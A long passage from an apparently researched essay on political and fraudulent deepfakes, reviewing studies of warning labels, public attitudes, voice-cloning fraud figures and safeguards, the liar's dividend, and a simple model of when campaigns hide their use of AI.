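Warnings about video have had similar results. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* cites work by Ternovski in which warnings led people to assume all the videos were fake. It also cites a study by Lewis and colleagues in which warnings doubled the rate of successful identification, but almost 80 percent of people still failed. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people who received a warning did about as well as people who didn't, and seemed more confident.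 Across the study, participants' accuracy averaged 65.64 percent and their confidence averaged 77.60 percent.

The best evidence for teaching comes from Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons:

- written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows;
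- the same tips with example fakes, including the well-known picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket;
- a timed game of finding the error in each fake;
- ten rounds of guessing whether a picture was real, with the answer after each guess and no tips;
- a paragraph on how image generators work.

Everyone then judged 15 new pictures, ten of them fake. The lessons raised the detection of fakes by up to 13 percentage points, and people remained as willing as before to accept real pictures as real, so teaching people to spot fakes doesn't have to spread distrust.

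Viewers learn much less from a labelled political ad, though. The label identifies the scene as fake but doesn't point out the floating saucer or the wrong hand in the mirror. The guessing game is the closest comparison, but its players had to guess before learning the answer, and half of their pictures were real. Someone who sees only labelled fakes gets no practice in telling fake pictures from real ones.

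Tips about visible errors also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made many of their examples with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, and newer systems make fewer of these errors. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), researchers recorded people's answers, brain activity and eye movements as they watched videos, and none of the three reliably distinguished real from fake. Viewers did worst with deepfakes of people they knew, judging only 23.15 percent of them correctly. If that holds for political video, even a well-designed course in spotting errors would barely help voters recognise a good deepfake of a familiar politician.

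Open examples might still teach people that a convincing video of a politician proves little by itself. A viewer who knows this might check who published a video, but she might also dismiss a genuine recording, as the people in Ternovski's study were apparently ready to do. Defenders of open use can reasonably claim that it makes people more aware of fake videos, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell which videos are fake.

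### Familiar fakes, persistent concern

Coming across harmless deepfakes does not appear to have made people in Britain relaxed about the rest by 2024. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,403 UK adults conducted just before that year's general election. In it, 49.3 percent said they had come across deepfakes made for entertainment or education, and 34.1 percent had come across deepfakes of politicians. Yet 90.4 percent were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4 percent were concerned about their effect on elections.

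On average, 9.1 percent of people said they had seen each of six political fakes that had really circulated, such as audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff. But 3.5 percent also said they had seen fakes the researchers had invented. From this gap, Sippy and colleagues estimate that an average of 5.7 percent had actually seen any given one of the six. Most of the concern can't have come from seeing those fakes.

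Awareness of deepfakes had grown quickly. In a 2022 survey across eight countries, including the UK, 71 percent of people didn't know what a deepfake was, while 82.7 percent of the 2024 sample had heard the term. Sippy and colleagues think that concern about elections may have grown as well, since a 2023 poll had put it at just over 70 percent. These surveys asked different questions of different people, so they give only a rough trend, but they don't show the fall in concern that normalization would predict.

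*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent survey experiment on AI in general, conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the UK and the US. People in all seven strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. They could still have grown used to deepfakes in particular.

### Which campaign uses people mind

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026), by the same team as the paper on regulation, reports three studies of what Americans think about AI in campaigns, with more than 7,600 participants in total. In the first, in April 2024, 1,199 people chosen to resemble the electorate each read short descriptions of several of fifteen uses and rated on a seven-point scale whether each use was "not how political campaigns should act". For eight of the uses, the table gives the share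 of ratings above the midpoint and the share of people who said the use worried them.

| Campaign use of AI | Violates norms | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Fake supporters on social media | 69.9% | 76.4% |
| Convincing deepfakes that flatter the candidate | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Convincing deepfakes that attack an opponent | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| Robocalls posing as the candidate or a volunteer | 64.1% | 68.8% |
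| Lifelike digital characters that talk to voters | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| Funny, fantastical pictures of the candidate | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy documents | 55.1% | 62.9% |
| Planning routes for door-to-door canvassing | 47.8% | 49.8% |

People disapproved of flattering deepfakes as much as hostile ones, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that the public will accept friendly "softfakes". Their ratings of playful and convincing fakes differed by about eleven percentage points. But they disliked AI in campaigns so widely that they rated playful pictures only a little worse than using AI to write emails.

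The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of disclosure. Jungherr and colleagues include "undeclared" use of AI for misleading media in their deceptive category, but the descriptions of deepfakes that participants read didn't mention labels. The playful pictures also differed from the convincing fakes in tone and realism. Nobody rated a realistic deepfake with a label against the same one without it, the comparison that defenders of open use most need.

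The second study tested how learning about these uses affects people's views. In June 2024, 1,985 Americans read either nothing or a paragraph on one of three topics: campaigns faking videos of opponents, routine office work, or personalised messages to voters. Those who read about the fakes objected to AI in campaigns more strongly than those who read nothing, by 0.65 points on the seven-point scale. They were also more likely to support stopping AI development altogether, at 38 percent compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing.

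The paragraph about faked videos also said that candidates from all parties use AI in their campaigns. If people excuse what everyone does, this should have softened readers' reaction, but their disapproval rose. Reading that everyone was doing it didn't make the practice acceptable to them, though disapproval might have risen further if the paragraph had blamed a single candidate. No group read that version.

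Another result from the same experiment is less helpful to defenders of open use, because learning about respectable uses of AI did make people more relaxed about it. Judging by the group estimates in an appendix to the preprint by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), people who read about office work or personalised messages objected to AI in campaigns less than people who read nothing, by roughly 0.8 and 1.0 points respectively. Their support for stricter oversight of AI in elections was also lower, by about half a point.

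People probably answered with the example they had just read in mind. News coverage usually gives them a different kind of example, since 63.58 percent of the 3,333 articles about AI in American elections that the researchers analysed dealt with deception and only 8.58 percent with campaign operations or outreach. Someone who has just read about automated emails may think "AI in campaigns" means emails, and still be appalled by a forged confession. But the questions covered AI in campaigns as a whole, so the study can't rule out that some of the tolerance extended to fakes. If it did, a law against deceptive fakes could lose public support as harmless uses became better known.

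### Disapproval without punishment

The main objection to relying on public disapproval is that voters may condemn a fake and still support the party that made it. The third study, also in June 2024, tested this on 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, about 1,500 of each. Some read that Democratic candidates were making fictional videos of their opponents, some read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

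Partisans held their own side to the rule, though less firmly. Democrats' sense that AI violated campaign norms rose by 0.84 points when Republicans were behind the deception and by 0.56 when Democrats were. Among Republicans, it rose by 0.54 points for Democratic deception and by a barely statistically significant 0.23 for Republican deception.

None of this led supporters to rate their own party lower, or independents to rate either party lower. The preprint's appendix shows one possible penalty from opponents. Republicans who read about Democratic fakes rated the Democratic Party 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale, but this was one of twelve comparisons and could easily be chance. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that public disapproval gives parties little electoral reason to avoid deceptive AI, at least in a country as polarised as the United States.

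One reply is that the study measured opinions of a whole party, which are hard to shift with one paragraph about unnamed candidates. A named candidate caught forging an opponent's voice a week before the vote might lose more support, especially in a primary, where voters can punish him without helping the other party. The researchers' tests could rule out only changes larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and smaller changes decide many elections. The researchers also acknowledge that short descriptions may have less effect than vivid videos and weeks of news coverage.

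A stronger reply is that disapproval can lead to legislation even when it doesn't change votes. Democrats who read about the fakes became more likely to support a halt to AI development, even when their own party was to blame. Such a halt would be a clumsy response to dishonest ads, and Jungherr and colleagues caution that public support often fails to produce legislation, as with American gun control. But a legislature that acted could fine a party for an unlabelled fake even if its voters forgave it.

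Without such a penalty, a party has little to lose by not labeling a fake. It may even gain, since a label can lower viewers' opinion of whoever added it. A consultant could sincerely believe that voters have a right to know and still advise his client to leave the label off.

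## The view that tools and incentives matter more than norms

On this view, nearly everyone who misuses deceptive AI is responding to incentives, as is a consultant who leaves off a label because labelling loses votes. People fake a voice or a face when the software is cheap, the result is good enough and they are unlikely to be caught, whether or not a party or charity has already published a labelled deepfake.

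Fraud is the strongest case for this view. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts 2025 losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, as reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, at $7.2 billion. It attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The people running these organisations seem very unlikely to have avoided voice cloning until someone respectable used it.

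Daepp and colleagues point out that scammers are already committing crimes, so using AI adds nothing to the risk they run. They may not need good fakes either. An advert with an unconvincing fake celebrity puts off sceptical people, who would only have wasted the scammer's time, and leaves the gullible ones. A voice clone has to be more convincing to fool a grandmother who knows her grandson's voice, so better software probably matters more for that kind of fraud.

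Foreign propagandists are similarly hard to deter. Taiwan made distributing deepfakes of election candidates a crime punishable by prison. Such a law can deter local campaigns and influencers, but not people working from a country that won't prosecute or extradite them. Those people have even less reason to care what Taiwanese voters find acceptable.

### What the fraud figures can settle

The FBI first tagged complaints involving AI in 2025. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all losses reported to it that year through its internet crime centre. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. In "distress" scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble. People who worry about voice clones often have these scams in mind, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to them.

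There is no official total for voice clone fraud. The FBI also describes criminals using cloned voices to order wire transfers from companies and to promote fake investments, but it doesn't separate those losses from losses to other AI scams. The trade publication PPC Land notes that a complaint gets the AI tag only if the person filing it mentions AI. The figures therefore omit victims who never realised the voice was a clone, so the true losses are probably higher. Because the tag is new, nobody can use it to check whether this fraud rose after a product launch or a well-known public use.

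People arguing about voice cloning often cite a much larger figure, the total lost to imposter scams of every kind, with or without AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) cites Federal Trade Commission data showing that Americans lost $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, losses had already reached $2.7 billion in 2023, so roughly two thirds of the increase had happened by the time cheap cloning services were just reaching the public.

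In Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, policy analyst Grace Gedye said cloning tools were making it "easier than ever" to impersonate someone's voice. She is surely right, but impostors were evidently succeeding without these tools. The figures fit the claim about incentives better than the claim about tools.

### The supply channel

On this view, legitimate use can still contribute to misuse, but through the market rather than through norms. Paying customers give a company that sells AI voices the money and the motive to make them more lifelike, lower its prices and simplify its software. Anyone can then use the improved product, including people who intend to misuse it.

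Ingram's *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* relays a Financial Times report on a plausible example. A pro-government news site in Bangladesh posted a video in which a news anchor accused American diplomats of interfering in the country's elections. The anchor was an AI avatar from HeyGen, a commercial video generator that costs as little as $24 a month, so whoever made the video didn't have to build their own avatar.

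The norm channel, by contrast, requires people to see a respectable use and change their minds about what is acceptable or common. The two channels make different predictions:

| | If supply drives misuse | If norms drive misuse |
|---|---|---|
| When misuse should rise | After a better or cheaper product comes out | After a respected actor's use becomes widely known |
| Where it should rise | Wherever people can get the product | Among people who admire or compete with that actor |
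| Effect of legitimate uses that the public never sees | The same as that of famous ones, for the same money | None |
| Effect of a public scandal | Little, unless it changes what companies sell | Less misuse, if people condemn the culprit |

No known study has measured the supply channel. It may be weak, because investors as well as customers pay for AI development, and some people who misuse AI don't need a commercial product. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they avoided developers' restrictions by running open-source models on their own machines.

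Even a strong supply channel would be a poor argument against disclosed deepfakes in particular. An author who pays to have a clone of her voice read her audiobook supports the software just as much as a campaign that pays the same amount to imitate its opponent. Labeling either one doesn't change the company's income. Rogelberg reported that American campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made ads by October 2026, but most of the cost of a political ad is usually airtime, not software. If campaigns stopped making deepfakes, the companies that sell the tools would probably lose little income.

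### How little stood in the way

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning companies' safeguards against misuse. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of them had not taken basic steps to stop customers from cloning a voice without permission. The testers used existing recordings of a staff member. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reported. The testers could "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio with these four, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

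Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this check by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript's check was stronger because it required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without a voice clone from another service. At the time, however, anyone could get such a clone from four other companies.

The sample was small, and not all of the companies answered Consumer Reports' questions. The test also measured how easy misuse would be, not how much was happening.

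More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America reported on one of the six again. Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia, and it now offers voice cloning from $19 a month. According to the complaint, prepared by UCLA law students, Speechify asks users to read out a script but doesn't check that they do, and they can skip the step by uploading an audio file. The testers generated audio of a frightened grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail money. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall. The federation is an advocacy group asking regulators to act against the company, so this is one side of a dispute. The complaint doesn't cover what the other five companies check now.

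Voice cloning was already cheap in 2024. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the audio for the original Biden call said it took him only 20 minutes and $1. Yet Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that people used ElevenLabs less for voice clones after it introduced a fee of only $1 a month. The researchers think this is because paying tied users to an account in their own name. The decline was the fact-checkers' impression rather than a count, and some users may have switched to a free tool. If the explanation is right, the risk of being identified deterred people more than the fee did. That supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't rule out norms, because someone who fears being identified may fear disgrace as well as prosecution.

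### The elections of 2024, and what changed

The best-known argument that political misinformation is not an AI problem comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

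People who wanted to deceive voters mostly didn't use AI. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, as AI-generated items. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than its supply. Partisans look for material that confirms what they already believe, and a crude edit satisfies them as well as a deepfake would. More fakes would mainly compete for the attention of the same people.

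This weakens an explanation based on tools as much as one based on norms. If a forger could always get what he needed for a few hundred dollars, cheaper software shouldn't change much. Kapoor and Narayanan made an exception for scams, four of which were in the database, because a more sophisticated video might fool more victims.

Their account of 2024 no longer describes American campaigns, which were spending heavily on AI-made ads by October 2026. The cost estimates are probably out of date too, since a realistic scene of a senator having beauty treatments would have cost more than a few hundred dollars without AI. Better tools do seem to have given campaigns opportunities they wanted. But the campaigns and political groups behind these ads were identifiable and had reputations, and in 2024 groups like these seemed to be the ones holding back.

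### Insiders who held back

Daepp and colleagues' *Generative Propaganda* is the best evidence that some people did hold back, and it counts against the claim that only tools and narrow self-interest matter. Around Taiwan's January 2024 election, they interviewed 35 people there who worked on tracking or countering propaganda. In June 2024, just after India's national election, they interviewed 37 people there, including consultants, influencers and advertisers who made political content themselves.

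The Indian creators used AI to make flattering songs and pictures, record holy wishes in candidates' cloned voices, and put opposition leaders' faces into a Bollywood scene in which the characters lament their failures. They also tailored videos to viewers' caste and occupation. A consultant from northern India could work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages to him. Serious fakes meant to damage an opponent were uncommon, although skilled people could easily have made them.

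Daepp and colleagues give three social reasons for this: fear of the law, fear for one's reputation, and the difficulty of making a fake fit what audiences already know. The last is a practical limit rather than a moral one. For example, Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, doubted a video in which an American politician backed a Taiwanese party, because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry.

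The other two are closer to norms. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the creator who turned down defamatory work in 2024, said he stopped making deepfakes after one of the actress Rashmika Mandanna became national news and the prime minister said deepfakes should be banned. He thought his business was over. Later he and other technologists published a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and he began putting a visible watermark on his work. Daepp and colleagues treat this mainly as fear of the law, but Jadoun spoke of the "negative connotations" that deepfakes had acquired. Public condemnation explains his change of mind, and software prices do not.

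These accounts are self-reported, and a creator who wants more clients has reason to sound scrupulous. The researchers also didn't interview any creators in Taiwan. Still, some of the Indian interviewees were frank about other kinds of deception. One influencer said that ChatGPT varies captions enough to keep fact-checkers from noticing that a wave of posts is paid for. Americans in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues objected to fake supporters at least as much as to hostile deepfakes. If Indians feel the same way, disapproval alone didn't restrain this practice, perhaps because it is hard to detect.

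Daepp and colleagues expected social and technical factors together to keep hostile political deepfakes largely in check. The 2026 American ads count against that prediction, though they come from a different country. Either the tools had become useful enough for campaigns to put up with the disapproval, or the disapproval had weakened, but spending totals don't show which.

### Whom norms reach

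What people have to lose is a better guide to whether norms affect them than how skilled they are or what software they use.

| Actor | What misuse puts at risk | Sensitivity to norms |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign staff and consultants | Clients, votes, a defamation case | High where voters or clients punish misuse |
| Influencers and known creators | An audience and future work | High |
| Anonymous supporters | Little, unless someone can identify them | Uncertain |
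| Troll groups and content farms | Accounts they can replace | Low |
| Foreign state operators | Little that the target country can take away | Low |
| Fraudsters | Little beyond what their crimes already risk | Very low |

Makers of sexual deepfakes don't fit neatly into any row. Daepp and colleagues say these makers often work where the law is unclear or unenforced, but also cite studies in which members of the makers' online communities worried about prosecution. Such people may ignore public disgust but still respond to an enforced law.

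If respectable examples do encourage misuse, the effect should appear first among consultants and creators who have reputations to protect. A rise in voice clone fraud after a political party publishes a labelled deepfake would be very weak evidence of this effect, because fraudsters already had enough reason to use the same software.

The groups also do business with each other. Indian campaigns can pay influencers and content farms to spread material for them. One person Daepp and colleagues interviewed had hired an operation to post comments for her, then found that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. Content farms like these have little reputation to lose and will work for either side, so how much work they get may depend on how scrupulous campaigns are. If open use made the consultants who hire them less scrupulous, it could increase hidden misuse by people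 who never cared about the norm.

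## Whether a label does what both sides expect of it

Critics of disclosed use fear that a label makes a fake look respectable. Defenders hope that viewers will learn from it what they are watching and will suspect anyone who leaves it off. Neither effect is likely if viewers don't notice the label, or if it disappears when somebody copies the clip. Even when viewers read the label, the content may persuade them, and they may trust unlabeled fakes more.

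### Missed and missing labels

In an experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs carried a credit, and some of the AI images carried a label. Participants later remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among participants who believed the picture was AI-made, even when the photograph was real.

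Most other experiments on labels use ones that are hard to miss, such as a warning shown before the video starts, so they probably overestimate the effect of a line of small print in a 30-second ad.

No known experiment has followed a labelled clip as people crop, copy and repost it. The risk that the label gets lost is obvious from cases like Eliot Higgins's pictures of Trump, which had a notice in the post but none on the images. Since September 2025, China has required a visible label and a second one in the file's metadata, with penalties for removing them. A clip that has lost its label is an unlabelled fake, so the damage can be estimated from experiments that show the same fake with and without a warning.

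### Persuasion after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They made it by swapping one actor's face for another's. In their second experiment, 86.5 percent of viewers who got no warning judged the official guilty based on the video, compared with 47.1 percent of those who first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control version, where noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, 10.4 percent did.

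The warning roughly halved the video's influence. A third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating a burger, had similar results. Of the unwarned viewers, 87.5 percent believed the confession, compared with 56 percent of the warned ones. If those figures held outside the experiments, removing a clip's label when copying it would increase the share of viewers who relied on the fake by 30 to 40 percentage points.

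Many of the warned viewers believed the warning, but across the three experiments, between 45 and 54 percent of those who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. The fictional setting may be part of the reason, since participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what was in the video, and some may have taken the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out explanations of this kind. Voters know more about a real senator, and many have already made up their minds about him. The groups were also small, with only 34 people seeing the specific warning before the fake video in the second experiment.

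A fake can also change how people feel about a politician without changing what they believe. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised the videos as fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded within a week, but it could still hurt a candidate attacked three days before an election.

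Labels have even less effect on how persuasive ordinary arguments are. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave Americans short messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some messages had a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, and others had none. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed participants' views, how accurate they thought the messages were or whether they would share them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the study had over 1,500 participants and that their views shifted by almost 10 points on average.

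That result isn't very worrying, because an argument about student athletes is just as good whoever wrote it. A confession is evidence only if somebody made it, so people have much more reason to discount a fake one. Other research has also found that labels on text can have an effect. In a survey of 3,861 British adults, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

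Viewers seem to trust their own eyes more than a notice. In the burger experiment, 30 of the warned viewers thought the fake was a deepfake. Of these, 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. To test how much such defects matter, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing*, showed 365 Americans an educational video about viruses, either as filmed or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The flaws in the synthetic versions made the video less credible, though people learned about as much from it. The researchers made their fakes with 2023 tools, and newer fakes will have fewer visible flaws to back up a label.

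### What viewers infer from a missing label

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes people more willing to share the false headlines left unmarked. In their second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. The first group was willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. The second was willing to share only 16.1 percent of the false headlines with a stamp, but 36.2 percent of those without one.

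In a third group, the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE". This slightly reversed the side effect, because readers could now tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. The side effect was also smaller when the warning was less conspicuous. In the first experiment, with 5,271 Americans, a smaller tag saying that fact-checkers disputed the story raised belief in untagged false headlines only from 22.0 to 22.9 percent.

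It can be reasonable to trust unmarked items more. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, four of the 20 unstamped headlines were false, compared with 16 of all 32, so a headline without a stamp was more likely to be true. Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that a perfectly rational reader would draw the same inference. The inference misleads readers when they overestimate how many fakes get a label.

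In a hypothetical feed, 30 of every 100 political videos are AI-made. If campaigns label 27 of them, three of the 73 unlabelled videos are AI-made, or about 4 percent. If they label only nine, 21 of the 91 unlabelled videos are AI-made, or about 23 percent. A viewer who has heard that the law requires labels might assume the first case, but most AI campaign videos in 2026 had no disclaimer, as in the second.

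AI labels appear to have a smaller version of the same side effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-generated or altered images, and asked whether each event had really happened. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw three of the six fakes marked either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the marked images by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, with no detectable difference between them. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

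That gain would be harmless, even useful, if it applied only to real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a statistically significant increase for real photographs but not for unlabelled fakes, though their study was too small to show that the two effects differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants in two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

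Worse, people can carry their judgement of a picture over to the claim beside it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) studied this with more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. According to a summary by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, participants relied heavily on the presence of a label and were more likely to accept unlabelled content even when it was false. They also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Readers may therefore doubt an accurate newspaper story because its AI illustration is labelled, and more readily believe a lie illustrated with an old, unlabelled photograph.

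These results are a problem for defenders of open use, who want people to treat a missing label as a sign of bad intent. Only someone who already knows that a video is AI-made, such as a reporter who has traced it, can read a missing label that way. To a viewer who doesn't know, it suggests that the video is real.

### Calling real footage fake

The liar's dividend is the opposite error, in which people doubt something true. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested it with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some then saw the politician dismiss the story as false or as a deepfake. One denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and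 another blamed the politician's opponents.

When a scandal was reported in text, falsely calling the story fake raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and support rose even among people from the opposing party. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. The false denial also won more support than an apology did, though a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

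The lie mostly failed when the scandal was on video. Only one of four tests, in which the politician blamed opponents in the November 2022 experiment, found a significant gain (0.14 standard deviations). People may have thought that video was hard to fake. That belief was reasonable in 2022 but is much less so now, so video probably protects less against this lie than it did then.

A false warning can make viewers discount a genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed real versions of their confessions and told some viewers that these were deepfakes. In the bribery experiment, the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. In the burger experiment, the share barely changed, from 83.3 to 78.9 percent. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less sure of Carter's guilt after watching the real confession, although it didn't make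 them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake.

None of these experiments showed people labelled campaign ads first, so they don't establish that disclosed use increases the liar's dividend. It could reduce it, because if viewers take unlabelled footage to be real, a politician should find it harder to convince them that an unlabelled recording of him is fake. Implied authenticity may therefore partly offset the liar's dividend, but a partisan could easily believe unlabelled videos of the other side and dismiss those of his own.

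### The penalty for labelling

In 2024 researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested how voters react to the AI labels that state laws require on political ads. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the work, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two online ads for fictional candidates for county commission. The ads had Michigan's label, Florida's label or none, and came from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate of no stated party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ads were.

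When attack ads had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label significantly lowered the attacker's rating and left the target's unchanged, which Brennen said the team had not expected. The result is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that a label makes an attack respectable, because these viewers gave the attacker no credit for being open.

Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. In July 2026 he was still unsure that AI-specific laws were making much difference, according to Michigan Public (2026). People who did react marked down candidates from their own party or from no party, but not those from the opposing party. Brennen's explanation was that opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much. The penalty is still awkward for campaigns, which use ads partly to raise money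 and get their own supporters to vote.

A label's wording also affected how people thought a video had been made. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and doesn't mention AI, while Florida's says that it was made wholly or partly with generative AI. People who saw Michigan's label tended to guess that the makers had used ordinary video editing. Of the three approaches participants considered, they least liked Michigan's, which requires a label only on deceptive ads. Members of both parties preferred labels on all uses of AI, even innocuous ones, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

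Labeling everything would spread the penalty to ads that deceive nobody. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos, and viewers became more distrustful even when a video contained no AI content. The association's members have an interest in laxer disclaimer laws, but the finding agrees with the university's.

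Explaining why AI was used might soften the reaction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it gave cost as the reason or offered only a disclaimer. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs. Amnesty International gave a similar explanation for its Colombian pictures but later withdrew them.

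### When hiding pays

A campaign that labels its AI ad is certain to lose some goodwill, while one that hides its use of AI loses goodwill only if somebody catches it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign has already made an AI ad and would lose 4 points of goodwill by labeling it, or 10 if caught without a label. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, the campaign would lose 10*q* points on average by hiding its use of AI, which is less than 4 whenever *q* is below 40 percent. A consultant who puts the chance at 25 percent would expect to lose 2.5 points by hiding it and 4 by labeling the ad.

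In general, someone is better off hiding their use of AI when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is less than the loss from labeling it.

| Situation | Cost of a label | Cost of getting caught | Hiding pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| A fine as painful as losing 10 more points | 4 | 20 | 20% |
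| Voters mind labels half as much | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Both changes together | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Supporters forgive most of the offence | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Better detection raises the chance of getting caught without changing the threshold. If reporters and platforms raised that chance from 25 to 50 percent, hiding would lose the campaign 5 points on average, and the campaign would do better to add the label. But reporters and platforms would have to expose the ad in time for voters or a regulator to respond. Implied authenticity makes this harder, because viewers who assume an unlabelled ad is real have no reason to report it.

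Jungherr and colleagues found that supporters didn't rate their own party lower after reading about its deceptive AI, which suggests that the last row of the table may be more accurate than the first. A fine would have to provide the penalty that partisan voters don't. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, federal law didn't regulate these ads as of June 2026, so a campaign's legal risk depended on the state.

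Consultants' ethical views could also discourage them from hiding their use of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey in which 68 percent of Republican consultants and 56 percent of Democratic ones said it would be ethical to make a campaign ad entirely with AI and disclose it. Only 20 percent and 11 percent, respectively, said the same of doing so without disclosure. Most consultants evidently don't consider the label a formality, though their advice to clients may differ.

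The campaign could also run an ordinary ad. If the fake would win 3 points before any penalty but lose a point overall with a label, the campaign would never run it openly. It would hide the AI if the chance of getting caught was below 30 percent and otherwise make an ordinary ad. A harsh public reaction to labels can therefore prevent some fakes, but where detection is poor it also leads some campaigns to hide their use of AI.

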